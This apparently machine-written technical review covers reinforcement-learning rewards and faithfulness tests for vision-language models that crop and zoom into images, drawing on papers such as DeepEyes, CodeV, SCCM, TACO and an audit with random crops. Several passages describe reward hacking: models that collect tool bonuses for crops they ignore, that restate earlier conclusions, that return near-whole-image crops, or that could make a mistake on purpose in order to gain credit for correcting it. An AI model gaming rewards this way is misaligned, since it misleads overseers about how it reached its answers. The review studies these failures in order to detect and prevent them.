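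A bonus can even make the crops worse. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained one starting model with several rewards, then showed GPT-4o only the returned crops and the question. When the model was trained with accuracy and format rewards alone, GPT-4o could answer 28.8% of the V* questions on which the model had cropped. When it was trained with Su and colleagues' curiosity reward, which gives a bonus for any tool use while tool use is rare, the figure was 7.9%.

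### Overlap and coverage

The most direct remedy is to compare the model's box with a reference box around the relevant object. The usual measure is IoU, the overlap of the two boxes divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the object fills a 100 × 100 pixel box, and the model makes a 200 × 200 crop that contains all of it. The overlap is 10,000 pixels and the combined area is 40,000, so the IoU is only 0.25, even though coverage, the share of the object inside the crop, is 100%. If the model instead makes a 100 × 100 crop that lies 30 pixels too far to the left, the overlap is 7,000 pixels and the combined area is 13,000. The IoU is then 0.54, although the crop cuts off 30% of the object. The larger crop is clearly better for reading a name painted around a lifebuoy, but it scores less than half as much.

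Where a reward sets its pass mark therefore matters a great deal. Wang and colleagues score each crop by

r = R_base · sign(u − h₀) + η · ⌊max(0, u − h₀) / Δh⌋

where u is the IoU and h₀ the pass mark. A crop above the pass mark earns R_base, plus a further η for each full step of Δh beyond it. A crop below the pass mark loses R_base. With h₀ at 0.2, the 200 × 200 crop passes, while at 0.5 it counts as an error.

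With the pass mark at 0.5, nearly all early crops failed and the model stopped cropping. At 0.2, it kept cropping, but only 75.5% of its crops hit the evidence. The final version, Visual Rationale Learning, starts with a low pass mark and raises it as the model improves. It also penalises repeated crops. The share of V* crops that hit the evidence rose from 28.2% in the starting model to 87.3%, while the number of crops per question fell from 2.65 to 1.04.

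Accuracy changed much less than box placement did. The full method scored 90.4% on V* in the ablation (90.1% in the main results). The model trained without the box reward stopped cropping altogether and still scored 87.6%, a difference of about five questions out of 191. Since a model can answer so many of these questions without crops, a well-placed box is weak evidence that the answer came from the crop. The model gets the full box reward once it writes the right coordinates, and it can then ignore the crop and repeat what it had already concluded from the photograph.

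Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Focus and Precise Cropping*, address the conflict between overlap and coverage by drawing several nested boxes for each question. In their example, the smallest box surrounds the lettering on a school sign and a larger one surrounds the whole sign. The model's box B earns

r_IoU = maxᵢ IoU(B, Bᵢ), if B covers more than 90% of the smallest box B₁

and nothing otherwise. Under this rule, the crop that cuts off 30% of the object earns zero. If the annotators had also drawn a 180 × 180 box around the lifebuoy and the rail behind it, a 200 × 200 crop containing that box would earn 0.81. Because few crops pass the 90% test early in training, the researchers add a reward that grows as the corners of the model's box approach those of the nearest reference box.

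They needed only 256 hand-annotated questions for this. With the photograph limited to 1,024 image tokens, this stage raised the model's score from 78.0% to 80.6% on V*, from 74.4% to 75.3% on the 4K version of HR-Bench and from 69.9% to 72.1% on the 8K version. Without the reward based on corner distance, the V* score fell to 76.4%. However, the 256 questions came from Lai and colleagues' harder search data, and the ablation has no run that used them with an outcome reward alone, so some of the improvement may come from practice on harder questions.

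### Making the crop more informative than the photograph

Box training is the second stage of Zhao and colleagues' method. The first stage keeps the usual bonus for correct answers that use a crop but changes the pictures. The researchers noticed that DeepEyes often states an answer, crops the image and then uses the crop only to confirm that answer. They attribute this to training in which the photograph and the crop had the same resolution. Cropping then removes the surroundings but adds no detail, so the model can earn its reward without learning to read the crop.

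Their remedy, the information gap, is to shrink the photograph but take crops from the original file. To decide how far to shrink it, they ask the model the question at lower and lower resolutions until its answer differs from its full-size answer. In the harbour example with a white lifebuoy, the model might still answer "white" at 1,000 × 750 pixels and switch to "orange" at 500 × 375. Training would then use the 500 × 375 picture, in which the model can still find the ferry but can no longer reliably tell the lifebuoy's colour.

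Compared with ordinary training, this raised accuracy by 5.7 points on V*, 6.5 on the 4K version of HR-Bench and 8.9 on the 8K version, all with the 1,024-token limit. The model also depended more on its crops. When the researchers replaced each crop with either the correct region or random noise, the difference in accuracy between the two on V* was 3.2 points after ordinary training and 11.0 after training with the information gap. They report this comparison only for the first stage, so it doesn't show whether the later box reward made the model depend on its crops even more.

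During the first stage, the boxes on V* came to match the reference boxes less closely. For questions about an object's attributes, IoU fell from 39.1% to 25.7% while accuracy rose from 72.2% to 80.0%. Zhao and colleagues explain that a larger crop carries more of the missing detail, so the outcome reward encourages the model to enlarge its boxes. A crop of the whole photograph would close the information gap as far as the limit on image tokens allows. The model also still gets the bonus for a crop it didn't use when it guesses correctly from the blurred picture.

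### Choosing boxes by their effect on the answer

If a box with less overlap can lead to better answers, overlap may be the wrong target. Carvalho, Dias and Martins (2025), in *CropVLM*, train a small model with 256 million parameters to draw one box per question. A separate model receives the whole image and the crop, and the box earns the log-probability that this second model gives to the correct answer:

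R = Σₜ log p(a*ₜ | image, crop, question, a*₍<ₜ₎)

where a*ₜ is the t-th token of the correct answer. All the boxes in a GRPO group share the same image and question. Once GRPO has subtracted the group's mean, what remains is mainly the difference that the choice of crop makes.

Carvalho and colleagues avoid scoring overlap partly because few datasets include reference boxes and human-drawn boxes often suit this task poorly. Model-drawn boxes have problems too. The researchers taught the cropping model the box format using boxes from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but the smallest of these missed the relevant area so often that the researchers enlarged them by a factor of 45. At the highest resolution, imitating the boxes lowered the average score on four benchmarks from 50.2 to 49.3. Reinforcement learning with the log-probability reward then raised it to 52.6.

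*Learning to Look Again* (2026) introduces GapSight, which also uses the answering model's loss to train its choice of crop. With InternVL2.5-8B, GapSight averages 64.3 on six benchmarks, compared with 57.2 for CropVLM and 52.3 without zoom.

The cropping model in CropVLM can't earn its reward by ignoring the crop, because it doesn't write the answer. But the model that writes the answer isn't trained on this reward, so nothing makes it rely on the crop. The reward also has a weakness on easy questions. If the answer is obvious from the whole image, all the boxes in a group produce almost the same log-probability. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then turns tiny differences into full-sized advantages, so training favours some boxes over others for no good reason.

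### Judging what the crop shows

A reward can also examine the returned crop directly. Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeV*, train a 7-billion-parameter model that crops images by writing Python code. Their training method, Tool-Aware Policy Optimization (TAPO), uses the reward

R = λ_acc · r_acc + λ_tool · (1/n) Σₜ r_tool(t)

where n is the number of tool calls and λ_tool is smaller than λ_acc. A judge model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, scores each call. It receives the question and the crop but not the model's reasoning or code, so a persuasive account of what the crop shows can't influence it. According to its scoring prompt, a crop earns 1 if it clearly shows at least one object from the question, 0.5 for a partial match and 0.25 for no match. Obvious misuse, such as repeating a crop that changes nothing, earns a penalty.

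Averaging the reward over the calls discourages the model from making unnecessary ones. A crop of the lifebuoy scores 1, but adding a crop of empty water lowers the average to 0.625. The minimum of 0.25 is harder to justify, because it can give a single useless crop a higher reward than no crop. For tasks that need no visual search, Hou and colleagues keep the tool reward close to zero and mainly penalise misuse.

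The ablation starts every run from the same cold start:

| Reward | Reasoning average | Perception average |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 51.2 | 67.5 |
| Accuracy and consistency | 50.4 | 67.6 |
| TAPO with GPT-5-nano as judge | 52.4 | 68.7 |
| TAPO with Qwen2.5-VL-32B as judge | 54.2 | 69.7 |

TAPO beat the accuracy-only reward by 3.0 points on reasoning and 2.2 on perception. The model trained with the accuracy-only reward drifted toward reasoning in text alone, while the model trained with TAPO kept using the tool. The choice of judge matters, since using GPT-5-nano as the judge gave less than half the gain on reasoning.

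Better crops are unlikely to explain all of the improvement. MMMU and MathVision, which test college-level knowledge and competition mathematics, account for almost three quarters of the gain on reasoning, though neither mainly tests small details. On MMMU, the full method scored 59.3, up from 52.8 with the accuracy-only reward. But a model trained without the cold start, which had mostly stopped using the tool, also scored 59.3. On V*, where cropping should help most, TAPO's advantage was 2.1 points, or four questions.

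The judge can give full marks to a poor crop. If the question is whether the lifebuoy hangs to the left of the ladder, a crop of the lifebuoy alone gets full marks but isn't enough to answer the question. Hou and colleagues chose this rule so that the model gets credit for finding one object at a time. A very large crop is supposed to fail when the object is too small to see clearly, but a large object stays visible even in a crop that size. In one run that the researchers list as unfaithful, the model has to say where a person stands relative to a recycling bin, and its final crop covers 73% of the picture.

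Most importantly, the judge never compares the crop with the answer. A model can return a crop that clearly shows a white lifebuoy, receive the full tool reward and still answer "orange". It then loses the accuracy reward, but if the lifebuoy were orange, it would receive both rewards even if it had ignored the crop.

### Requiring the crop to be enough on its own

Liu and colleagues set a stricter test, in which a judge has to answer the question from the crops alone. Their method, Sufficient-Component Cause Model (SCCM) learning, uses the reward

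R = r_acc + r_format + α · r_s · r_m

where r_s is 1 if the judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, gives the correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. The judge also receives the position of each crop, which helps with questions about where objects are. A crop that shows only the lifebuoy would now fail the question about the ladder, unless the judge guessed.

The other factor, r_m, rewards small crops. It is the group's average number of crop tokens divided by this rollout's number, capped at 2. Suppose four rollouts return crops of 100, 200, 300 and 600 tokens, each sufficient for the judge. The average is 300, so r_m is 2 (after the cap), 1.5, 1 and 0.5. With α at 0.5, the crops add 1.0, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 to the reward. Because the two factors are multiplied, a small crop adds nothing to the reward if the judge can't answer from it. r_m only works if smaller regions produce fewer tokens, so it would be nearly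 useless with software that enlarges every crop to the same size.

After training with this reward, the model produced crops that let GPT-4o answer 75.9% of the V* questions, compared with 7.9% after training with the curiosity reward. Measuring with GPT-4o instead of the judge used in training guards against crops that suit only that judge. The model called the tool once per question and cropped to 4.3% of the image on average.

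Without r_m, the model took the obvious shortcut of calling the tool twice per question and returning nearly the whole image each time, for a combined crop area of 199% of the image. GPT-4o could answer only 58.1% of the V* questions from these crops. On HR-Bench, however, GPT-4o did better with them than with the small crops (58.6% to 51.4% on the 4K version). Pressure to crop tightly can therefore lead the model to cut out something needed to answer the question.

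A crop may also be rewarded as sufficient because the judge guessed correctly. The judge is prompted to answer "I don't know" when it can't see enough, but it may still answer "orange" from a blurred patch because most lifebuoys are orange. The crop term also doesn't depend on the model's own answer. If a right answer gets 1, a wrong answer with a very tight, sufficient crop gets the same total reward as a right answer with a useless crop. The reward therefore trains the model to find evidence that another model can use, but doesn't directly train it to use that evidence itself. Even after this training, replacing the crops with noise caused no significant drop in accuracy. In a similar test of CodeV, ruining the crops changed fewer than one answer in ten.

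### Removing the evidence during training

A model that has to give a different answer when the evidence disappears can't rely entirely on its expectations. In *DeFacto*, Xu, Jing and colleagues (2025) train Qwen2.5-VL on three versions of each picture: the original, one with the relevant region masked and one with irrelevant regions masked. The last version stops the model from learning that any masked patch means "unknown". They find the relevant regions by having a vision-language model list the objects that matter to the question and a detector locate them. This produced about 100,000 training images without manual annotation.

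| Picture | Correct answer | Wrong answer | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, or irrelevant regions masked | Reward | No reward | Penalty |
| Relevant region masked | Largest penalty | Penalty | Reward |

If the mask hides an orange lifebuoy, the answer "orange" receives a larger penalty than "green", because a correct answer without the evidence must come from guesswork or background knowledge. Another reward scores the boxes the model writes out as evidence. It rises with their IoU with relevant regions, falls with their IoU with irrelevant ones, and doesn't apply when the relevant region is masked.

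Xu and colleagues compared the full method with reinforcement learning on the same data using only the rewards for correct answers and format. On 1,500 questions with hand-drawn boxes, the full method raised accuracy from 56.8% to 60.8%. It also raised a detection score that requires both a well-placed box and a right answer from 20.9 to 35.5. Accuracy rose from 58.4% to 71.0% on VSR, a benchmark about spatial relations, but fell from 85.9% to 83.6% on ScienceQA. The full method adds the abstention reward and the box reward together, so the comparison can't show which one helped.

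When the researchers masked the hand-drawn regions, the trained model abstained on 64.1% of the questions, compared with 33.1% for DeepEyes, which had no training in abstention. When they replaced the whole picture, the trained model abstained on 61.4%, so it still gave a definite answer to more than a third of the questions. Xu and colleagues conclude that correct answers depend on the visual evidence.

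That conclusion goes too far, because detecting that an object is missing is easier than identifying its colour. A model could learn to answer "unknown" when it finds no lifebuoy and "orange" whenever it finds one, which would work on masked pictures but fail on a green lifebuoy. Training on pictures with a changed detail and a matching change in the answer would prevent this, but it would require more careful editing than masking. DeFacto also masks the picture before the model writes anything, and the model writes its boxes as text without getting a crop back. The training therefore makes the answer as a whole depend more on the image, but it doesn't teach the model to use a later re-check.

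### Crediting each call for what it changed

Even a good reward for a crop loses much of its effect if training spreads it evenly over the whole rollout, as ordinary GRPO does. Wang and colleagues therefore multiply the advantage of each crop call by a factor that depends on the crop's IoU score. If the factors are 1.5 and 0.5, then in a rollout with an advantage of +1, a crop of the lifebuoy gets +1.5 and a crop of the water gets +0.5. When the advantage is −1, the factors swap, so the lifebuoy crop gets −0.5 and the water crop gets −1.5.

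Without this adjustment, the share of crops that hit the evidence fell from 87.3% to 78.2%, and V* accuracy fell from 90.4% to 88.9%. But an idle crop in a successful rollout still gets some positive credit, and the factor depends only on where the box lies. A method for search agents, also called *TAPO* (2026), assigns credit by comparing rollouts. If a failed rollout contains nearly the same tool call as a successful one, the method offsets the penalty on that call. This keeps a good crop from being penalized for a wrong conclusion, but it can also protect an idle crop if a similar one happened to occur in a successful rollout.

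Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, measure the effect of a call on the model's own answer. Just before the call, they make the model give a short answer, a₁. After it has received the crop and reasoned about it, they do the same again and get a₂. A correct answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and a missing one 0. The value of the call is

Δ = r(a₂) − r(a₁)

A crop that changes the model's answer from "orange" to the correct "white" has a value of +2, and one that changes it from "white" to "orange" has a value of −2. If the model was right both before and after the crop, the value is zero, however well the box fits the lifebuoy. The method needs no judge and no reference boxes.

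The values also determine which parts of the rollout receive the advantage from the final answer:

| Before the call | After the call | Parts that receive the final-answer advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | The whole rollout |
| Right | Wrong | The call and everything after it |
| Right | Right | Only the reasoning before the call |
| Wrong | Wrong | Only the reasoning before the call |

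An unnecessary crop therefore gets no credit for a right answer, and an unsuccessful crop on a hard question is not penalized. A second advantage, based on Δ itself, applies to the whole rollout with a weight of 0.15, except when the call has made the answer worse.

The model trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 89.6% on V*, 83.8% on the 4K version of HR-Bench and 81.6% on the 8K version. The newer Qwen3-VL-8B also improved, from 86.4% to 92.9% on V*. The trained 7B model was also faster than other models with tools, taking 2.3 seconds per question on V* compared with 3.0 for Thyme. Feng and colleagues attribute the speed to fewer unnecessary tool calls.

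Rewarding the difference between the two answers' scores was essential. When the researchers rewarded the sum, the model learned to write its conclusion early, because that raised both scores. The average over five benchmarks fell from 72.0 to 67.5, and the training reward ended below that of plain GRPO. Applying the final-answer advantage to every token lowered the average to 70.0. The main ablation lists no benchmark scores for plain GRPO, so it doesn't show how much the whole method improves on ordinary reinforcement learning.

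Of the rewards here, TACO's fits a re-check best because it compares the answers before and after the look. But the model can exploit this difference, Δ, too. Suppose all eight rollouts on a question use the tool and end with the right answer. Two start out wrong and correct themselves, and six are right from the start. If their formatting is equal, the final-answer advantage is zero for all eight, but the advantage based on Δ is +1.73 for the two that corrected themselves and −0.58 for the other six. The model can avoid that penalty by not calling the tool, as intended, or by making a mistake first and then correcting it, much as Thyme learned to begin with a poor crop. The low weight limits this incentive but doesn't remove it.

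The value of a call also depends on everything the model writes after it. If the model receives a crop of the water, ignores it, thinks for another hundred tokens and answers "white", the call still gets a value of +2. A further comparison, in which the model continues from the same point with a blank crop, would help separate the effect of the crop from that of thinking for longer.

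## Judging the crops and replacing them with noise

Researchers can test a trained crop-and-zoom model in two ways that need little compute, and a model can do well on one test and badly on the other. The first is to ask a judge model whether the returned crops show the relevant object, which takes only the transcripts and a few hundred calls to the judge. The second is to replace the crops with noise, keep everything the model wrote, and have it give its final answer again. In the harbour example, the judge would check whether the crop shows the lifebuoy, and the noise test would show whether the model still answers "orange" with noise in place of the crop.

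### Whether the crop shows the object

Hou and colleagues gave GPT-4o the question and one crop at a time, without the model's reasoning, and asked whether the crop clearly shows any object or content that the question mentions. A rollout counted as faithful if GPT-4o answered yes for at least one crop. The published rate is the share of correct answers that come from faithful rollouts.

On V*, the rate was 57% for DeepEyes and 43% for Pixel Reasoner. If the judge was right, roughly half of these models' correct answers came without any crop showing something the question mentioned, so the models must have read the answer from the whole photograph or guessed it. The rate was about 80% for CodeV, which was trained with TAPO's reward for crops that show an object from the question. CodeV answered 84.8% of all the questions correctly, and on 68.0% of all the questions it gave a correct answer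 with a matching crop.

However, the test favours CodeV because it applies nearly the same rule as that reward, but with a different judge. The 80% is good evidence that the training achieved its target, but weaker evidence that CodeV's crops are better in other respects.

Like the reward, the test accepts a crop that shows only one of two objects, and about 40% of the V* questions are about the relative positions of two objects. In one run that Hou and colleagues list as unfaithful, the question is whether a mailbox is to the left or right of a woman. According to the model's reasoning, its first crop shows the woman's face and a wall but no mailbox. This run should still pass the test, because the woman is an object in the question.

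Instead of using a judge, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared crops with boxes that annotators drew around the evidence needed for each of 200 questions. A crop passes if it covers more than half of the box, or if more than half of the crop lies inside it. This removes the judge's errors, but a crop of the whole photograph would pass. On the 100 questions that mainly test perception, DeepEyes gave 79 correct answers, 41 of them (52%) with a passing crop. That percentage is close to Hou and colleagues' figure for V*. Mini-o3 was less accurate, at 73%, but about 89% of its correct answers came with a passing crop.

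Answers without a crop can distort these rates. Thyme's rate on V* is only about 8% under Hou and colleagues' rule, mostly because fewer than one in ten of its rollouts used a tool. Li and colleagues' percentages for Thyme seem to cover only the 16 perception questions on which it cropped, and nearly half of its correct answers on those questions had a passing crop. Counting the answers without crops separately would help avoid this distortion.

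### Whether the crop supports the answer

Liu and colleagues use GPT-4o as a judge to compute two stricter scores. For relevance, which the paper's first version called reliability, the judge receives the question, the crops with their positions and the model's answer. It decides whether the crops support everything in that answer. For sufficiency, the judge has to answer the question from the crops, as in their SCCM reward. Each result is the majority of five judgments.

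On V*, relevance was 50.0% for DeepEyes, 26.2% for Pixel Reasoner and 61.3% for the model trained with SCCM. Sufficiency was 59.4%, 41.0% and 75.9%, respectively. When people labelled the same V* runs, they agreed with GPT-4o about 90% of the time on both scores. The exact percentages are less dependable than this agreement suggests, because rewording the judge's prompts raised the SCCM-trained model's relevance from 61.3% to 71.2% on the same crops. The three models ranked in the same order on V* with the new prompts, and also with Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge.

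Rates from different papers are even harder to compare. On the 8K version of HR-Bench, Liu and colleagues' judge could answer 26% of the questions from DeepEyes' crops. Hou and colleagues' results for the same model and benchmark imply that only about 10% of its correct answers had a crop showing any object from the question. A crop that is enough to answer a question should nearly always show such an object. Lucky guesses by the judge may explain some of the gap, but the two set-ups probably also produced or judged the crops differently.

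Benchmark-wide averages hide a large difference between question types. The table compares sufficiency with the models' own accuracy on V*, for answers that used a crop.

| Model | Attribute: sufficient crops | Attribute: accuracy | Position: sufficient crops | Position: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 85.4% | 90.4% | 19.4% | 86.8% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 45.0% | 90.1% | 34.7% | 83.3% |
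| SCCM-trained | 89.6% | 93.9% | 55.3% | 86.8% |

DeepEyes' crops cover less than 1% of the photograph on average, so they seldom include two objects that are far apart. The model still answers most position questions correctly because it also has the whole photograph. The crops may even have helped, for example by confirming that a blur on the left is the lifebuoy, while the photograph showed where the blur was relative to the ladder. Low sufficiency on position questions is therefore weak evidence that a crop is useless. Pixel Reasoner's attribute score is more worrying, because a crop should help the model identify an object's colour or material.

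### Keeping the text and replacing the crops

A judge's assessment of a crop doesn't show whether the model used it. To test whether it did, Liu and colleagues took finished runs, replaced the returned crops with random noise, and had the model give its final answer again after its original reasoning. In other tests, they replaced each crop with one from the wrong part of the photograph or masked the relevant object inside the crop. For comparison, they left the crops alone and had a language model insert a mistake into the reasoning.

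The table gives the change in V* accuracy, in percentage points, for answers that used a crop.

| Model | Noise | Wrong region | Object masked | Mistake in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −0.52 | −1.05 | −0.52 | −13.09 |
| Pixel Reasoner | +0.55 | −1.64 | −1.09 | −8.20 |
| SCCM-trained | −3.14 | −3.66 | −2.62 | −17.80 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner largely ignore their crops and appear to rely on textual reasoning alone. For DeepEyes, the contrast between 0.52 points for noise and 13.09 points for altered text is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two changes are not equivalent. The inserted mistake has to be one of the wrong answer options, and the prompt requires it to replace every mention of the correct value. For example, "the lifebuoy is orange" becomes "the lifebuoy is green", where green is one of the options. Noise removes evidence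 without suggesting any answer. A fair comparison would match the altered text with a crop showing a green lifebuoy, or the noise with reasoning that has the colour deleted.

The altered-text results are also evidence that DeepEyes doesn't use text alone. When its reasoning was changed to support a wrong option, its accuracy fell from 89.0% to about 76%, so it still usually chose the correct one. Unless the correct value remained elsewhere in the text, DeepEyes must have taken it from the photograph or the crop. Combining the wrong text with noise crops would help show which. If accuracy fell further than with wrong text alone, that would suggest the real crops had been correcting some of the mistakes.

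Training with SCCM made the model more sensitive to its text as well as its crops. The mistake lowered the SCCM-trained model's score by 17.80 points, more than twice the drop for Pixel Reasoner, the baseline that Liu and colleagues built on. The SCCM-trained model's larger drop under noise therefore doesn't show that it came to rely on the crops more than on its own text.

### How much a p-value of 0.0703 can support

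The SCCM-trained model's drop of 3.14 points under noise amounts to six answers out of 191. Liu and colleagues tested it with McNemar's test, which uses only the answers that switched between right and wrong. If the noise had no systematic effect, each switch would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The published figures fit seven answers lost and one gained. The probability of a split at least that uneven in eight tosses is

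p = 2 · (1 + 8) / 2⁸ = 0.0703

where 1 counts the ways to get no gains, 8 counts the ways to get exactly one, and the factor of 2 covers equally uneven splits in the other direction. The result misses the paper's own threshold of 0.05.

With crops from the wrong region, the figures fit seven answers lost and none gained, which gives p = 2/2⁷ = 0.0156 and passes the threshold. A single answer therefore determines whether the result is significant. All three ways of spoiling the crop lower this model's V* accuracy by similar amounts, so a small real effect is plausible. But the effect didn't appear consistently on HR-Bench. On the 4K version, replacing the crops with noise raised the model's accuracy by 1.0 point, though that change wasn't significant either.

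The number of questions also limits what a null result can rule out. On V*, a net loss must be at least six answers to reach the threshold, and six is enough only if no answers are gained. DeepEyes' net loss of one answer is therefore consistent with no effect or with a real effect of a point or two.

A p-value depends on the number of answers as well as the size of the effect. Under noise, Pixel Reasoner lost 2.04 points on the single-object questions of HR-Bench's 8K version (p = 0.0386). This is smaller than the 3.14-point drop but has a lower p-value because the 8K version has many more answers. The p-value of 0.0386 may be too low, since the answers to HR-Bench's rotated versions of the same question aren't independent.

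Testing whether SCCM made the model depend more on its crops requires comparing the two models' net losses directly, rather than their p-values. Under noise, the SCCM-trained model had a net loss of six answers, and DeepEyes had a net loss of one. With about eight switches in the first model and three in the second, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about three answers. The observed gap of five suggests that SCCM increased the dependence, but a larger benchmark would be needed to settle the question.

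### What the kept text gives away

The main problem with this test is that the kept text may already describe the clean crop, and testing more questions wouldn't solve it. Suppose the model can't make out the lifebuoy's colour in the photograph. It requests a crop, sees an orange ring and writes "the crop shows that the lifebuoy is orange." Researchers then replace the crop with noise but keep that sentence. The model reads the sentence and still answers "orange", so replacing the crop has no effect even though the answer came entirely from it.

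A model that ignored the crop and repeated its first impression would give the same result. This is a practical concern because changing the stored image vectors in Osaka and colleagues' counting tasks no longer changed the answers once the model had written down the colours.

The noise test therefore measures only what the crop still contributes after the model has written about it. A clear drop would mean that the final answer depends on the crop even with the text available. A null result is much harder to interpret. Researchers could at least measure how common this problem is by marking the runs in which the text after the crop states the answer, and reporting the other runs separately.

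Replacing the crop before the model writes anything about it avoids the leak. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gave DeepEyes random crops during the run, and the model's V* accuracy went from 83.3% to 83.8%. The kept text therefore probably wasn't hiding a large effect for DeepEyes.

### When the two tests disagree

*FaithEyes* (2026) cites Hou and colleagues' finding as evidence that many crops are "decorative or misaligned". A judge can identify a misaligned crop, but a decorative one may show the lifebuoy perfectly and still have no effect on the answer.

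CodeV seems to make many such crops. About 80% of its correct V* answers came with a matching crop, yet only 8.0% of its answers changed when Hou and colleagues replaced its crops with noise during the run. One likely reason is that a model often strongly favors the correct answer before it crops, so even an ideal crop can add very little. Wang and colleagues found that before 37% of DeepEyes' crop calls on V*, the correct option's probability already exceeded that of every wrong option by more than 0.95. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the figure was 64%.

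A crop made during a re-check may be useful even if the answer stays the same. If the model correctly wrote "orange" and then cropped an orange lifebuoy, it should keep its answer. Testing whether it would have noticed a mistake requires replacing the crop with one that shows a different colour, not with noise.

A good crop also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. On Li and colleagues' 100 reasoning questions, which require background knowledge as well as a visible detail, Mini-o3 produced a passing crop but a wrong answer 28% of the time. The count doesn't show whether it ignored those crops or read them correctly and then drew the wrong conclusion.

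In the opposite case, a crop misses the object but changes the answer. In the DeepEyes example with the awning, the second crop shows something blue instead of the awning. A judge should reject that crop, but the wrong answer, blue, appears to depend on it.

A crop can be useful even if it doesn't show the object the question is about. Suppose a photograph shows two ferries in a harbour, and the question is what colour the lifebuoy on the *Aurora* is. The model crops the name on one hull, identifies which ferry is the *Aurora*, and then reads the lifebuoy's colour from the full photograph. If the judge only checks whether the crop contains a lifebuoy, it will reject this crop, although without it the model might have described the lifebuoy on the wrong ferry.

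## Replacing the returned crop during a run

Replacing the crop while the model is still working avoids the main problem with the noise test on finished runs, which is that the kept text can reveal what the real crop showed. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang et al., August 2026) audits six open models this way on five benchmarks that ask about small details, including V* and both versions of HR-Bench.

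### Three routes to the answer

The audit starts from a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. It connects the photograph and question, the tool call, the returned crop and the answer by three routes:

- On the direct path, the model answers from the photograph and the question, without any help from the tool.
- On the path through the crop, the call selects a region, and what the crop shows changes the answer.
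- On the shortcut, the call changes the answer regardless of what comes back. A model that has just asked to zoom in on "the orange lifebuoy" may become surer that the lifebuoy is orange.

The shortcut can carry real information, since the model bases its boxes on the photograph, though Wang and colleagues regard it as undesirable. Suppose the question is whether the lifebuoy hangs to the left of the ladder. Once the model has written a box for each, the coordinates contain the answer, whatever the crops show.

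*Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (2026) trained models to write tool calls without receiving any images in return. Versions that did receive the images scored at most about one point higher on individual benchmarks. The paper concludes that much of the gain usually credited to visual tools comes from the text written before the image arrives.

### Random crops throughout a run

Wang and colleagues turned the tool off by replacing each model's system prompt with a plain instruction to reason step by step, leaving the weights unchanged. To test the crops, they left the tool on but answered every call with a crop of the same shape from a random place in the photograph. A random crop is harder to recognise as a fault than noise because it looks like an ordinary result. The table gives accuracy on V*, in percent.

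| Model | No tool | Real crops | Random crops | Random crops, forced to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | – |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | – |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 73.0 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 36.6 |

The tool helped five of the six models on V*, by 3.0 to 6.9 points. On other benchmarks, its effect ranged from a loss of 3.7 points for Qwen3-VL-8B on real-world scenes to a gain of 21.3 points for Mini-o3 on a test set built by Mini-o3's developers. The size of the V* gains is uncertain. Mini-o3 averaged 85.1% on V* with the tool over four repeated runs, which would roughly halve its gain.

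Turning the tool off removes the crops but also changes the prompt. Thyme, for example, kept 2.0 points of its 3.0-point gain when the crops were random, so most of the gain seems to come from the prompt or from chance. But Thyme called the tool on only about one question in ten, so random crops could hardly have lowered its score much.

DeepEyes is a clearer case because it made about one call per question and random crops had no measurable effect on its accuracy. In one run, from a version of the test that replaced the crop with pure noise, the question asked what a glove was made of. DeepEyes wrote that the glove looked like rubber and zoomed in "to confirm its material". After this re-check returned the noise image, it wrote that the glove "is indeed" made of a flexible material that matches rubber.

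Mini-o3 and the two Qwen3-VL models reacted very differently. Asked about the same glove, Mini-o3 detected that its random crop didn't show the glove and tried another box. Retries can continue up to a limit of 12 calls. Mini-o3's average rose from 2.1 calls per question to 9.1, and 84.8% of its runs reached the limit. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the average rose from 1.1 to 6.5, and 59.2% of runs reached the limit. A run that ends without an answer counts as wrong, so unfinished searches account for much of the fall in accuracy.

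In another experiment, when a model reached the call limit, the researchers told it that it had no more calls and must answer. Qwen3-VL-8B recovered to 73.0%, while Mini-o3 reached only 36.6%. Wang and colleagues take the remaining drop as evidence that the random crops deprived the models of useful information, though they acknowledge that other reactions may contribute.

Those other reactions probably account for most of the drop. With random crops, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 11.2 points below its score without the tool, and Mini-o3 scored 45.7 points below. If the crops had only withheld information, both models should have done about as well as they did without the tool. A long series of irrelevant crops apparently also lowers accuracy by misleading the model or filling its context with failed attempts. With a plain black image instead, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.8%, about twice its score with random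 crops. In the published example, it treated the black image as a technical fault and went back to the photograph.

The collapse is still good evidence that these three models process their crops, because a model that ignored them would have had no reason to keep trying. It is weaker evidence that they read details from the crops, since a model could detect that a crop contains no lifebuoy and still take the lifebuoy's colour from its earlier text.

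### Visual Evidence Gain

Replacing a single crop avoids these long detours. Wang and colleagues stop a run at a tool call, keep the model's text up to and including that call, and return either the real crop or a random one. They then add the marker that opens the model's final answer and read the probabilities of the option letters. The model writes nothing between receiving the crop and answering, so no text can reveal what the crop shows.

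From these probabilities they compute a gap

g = p(correct option) − p(most likely wrong option)

which runs from −1, when the model is certain of a wrong answer, to 1, when it is certain of the right one. They measure it before the call, after the real crop and after a random crop. Visual Evidence Gain is the improvement from the real crop minus the improvement from a random one:

VEG = (g_real − g_before) − (g_random − g_before)

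Suppose the gap in favour of the lifebuoy's true colour is 0.20 before the call, 0.80 after the real crop and 0.35 after a random one. The real crop increased the gap by 0.60. The random crop, which showed something irrelevant, increased it by 0.15, so 0.15 of the real crop's gain came from the shortcut. The Visual Evidence Gain is therefore 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45. In practice, the researchers average over three random crops for each call.

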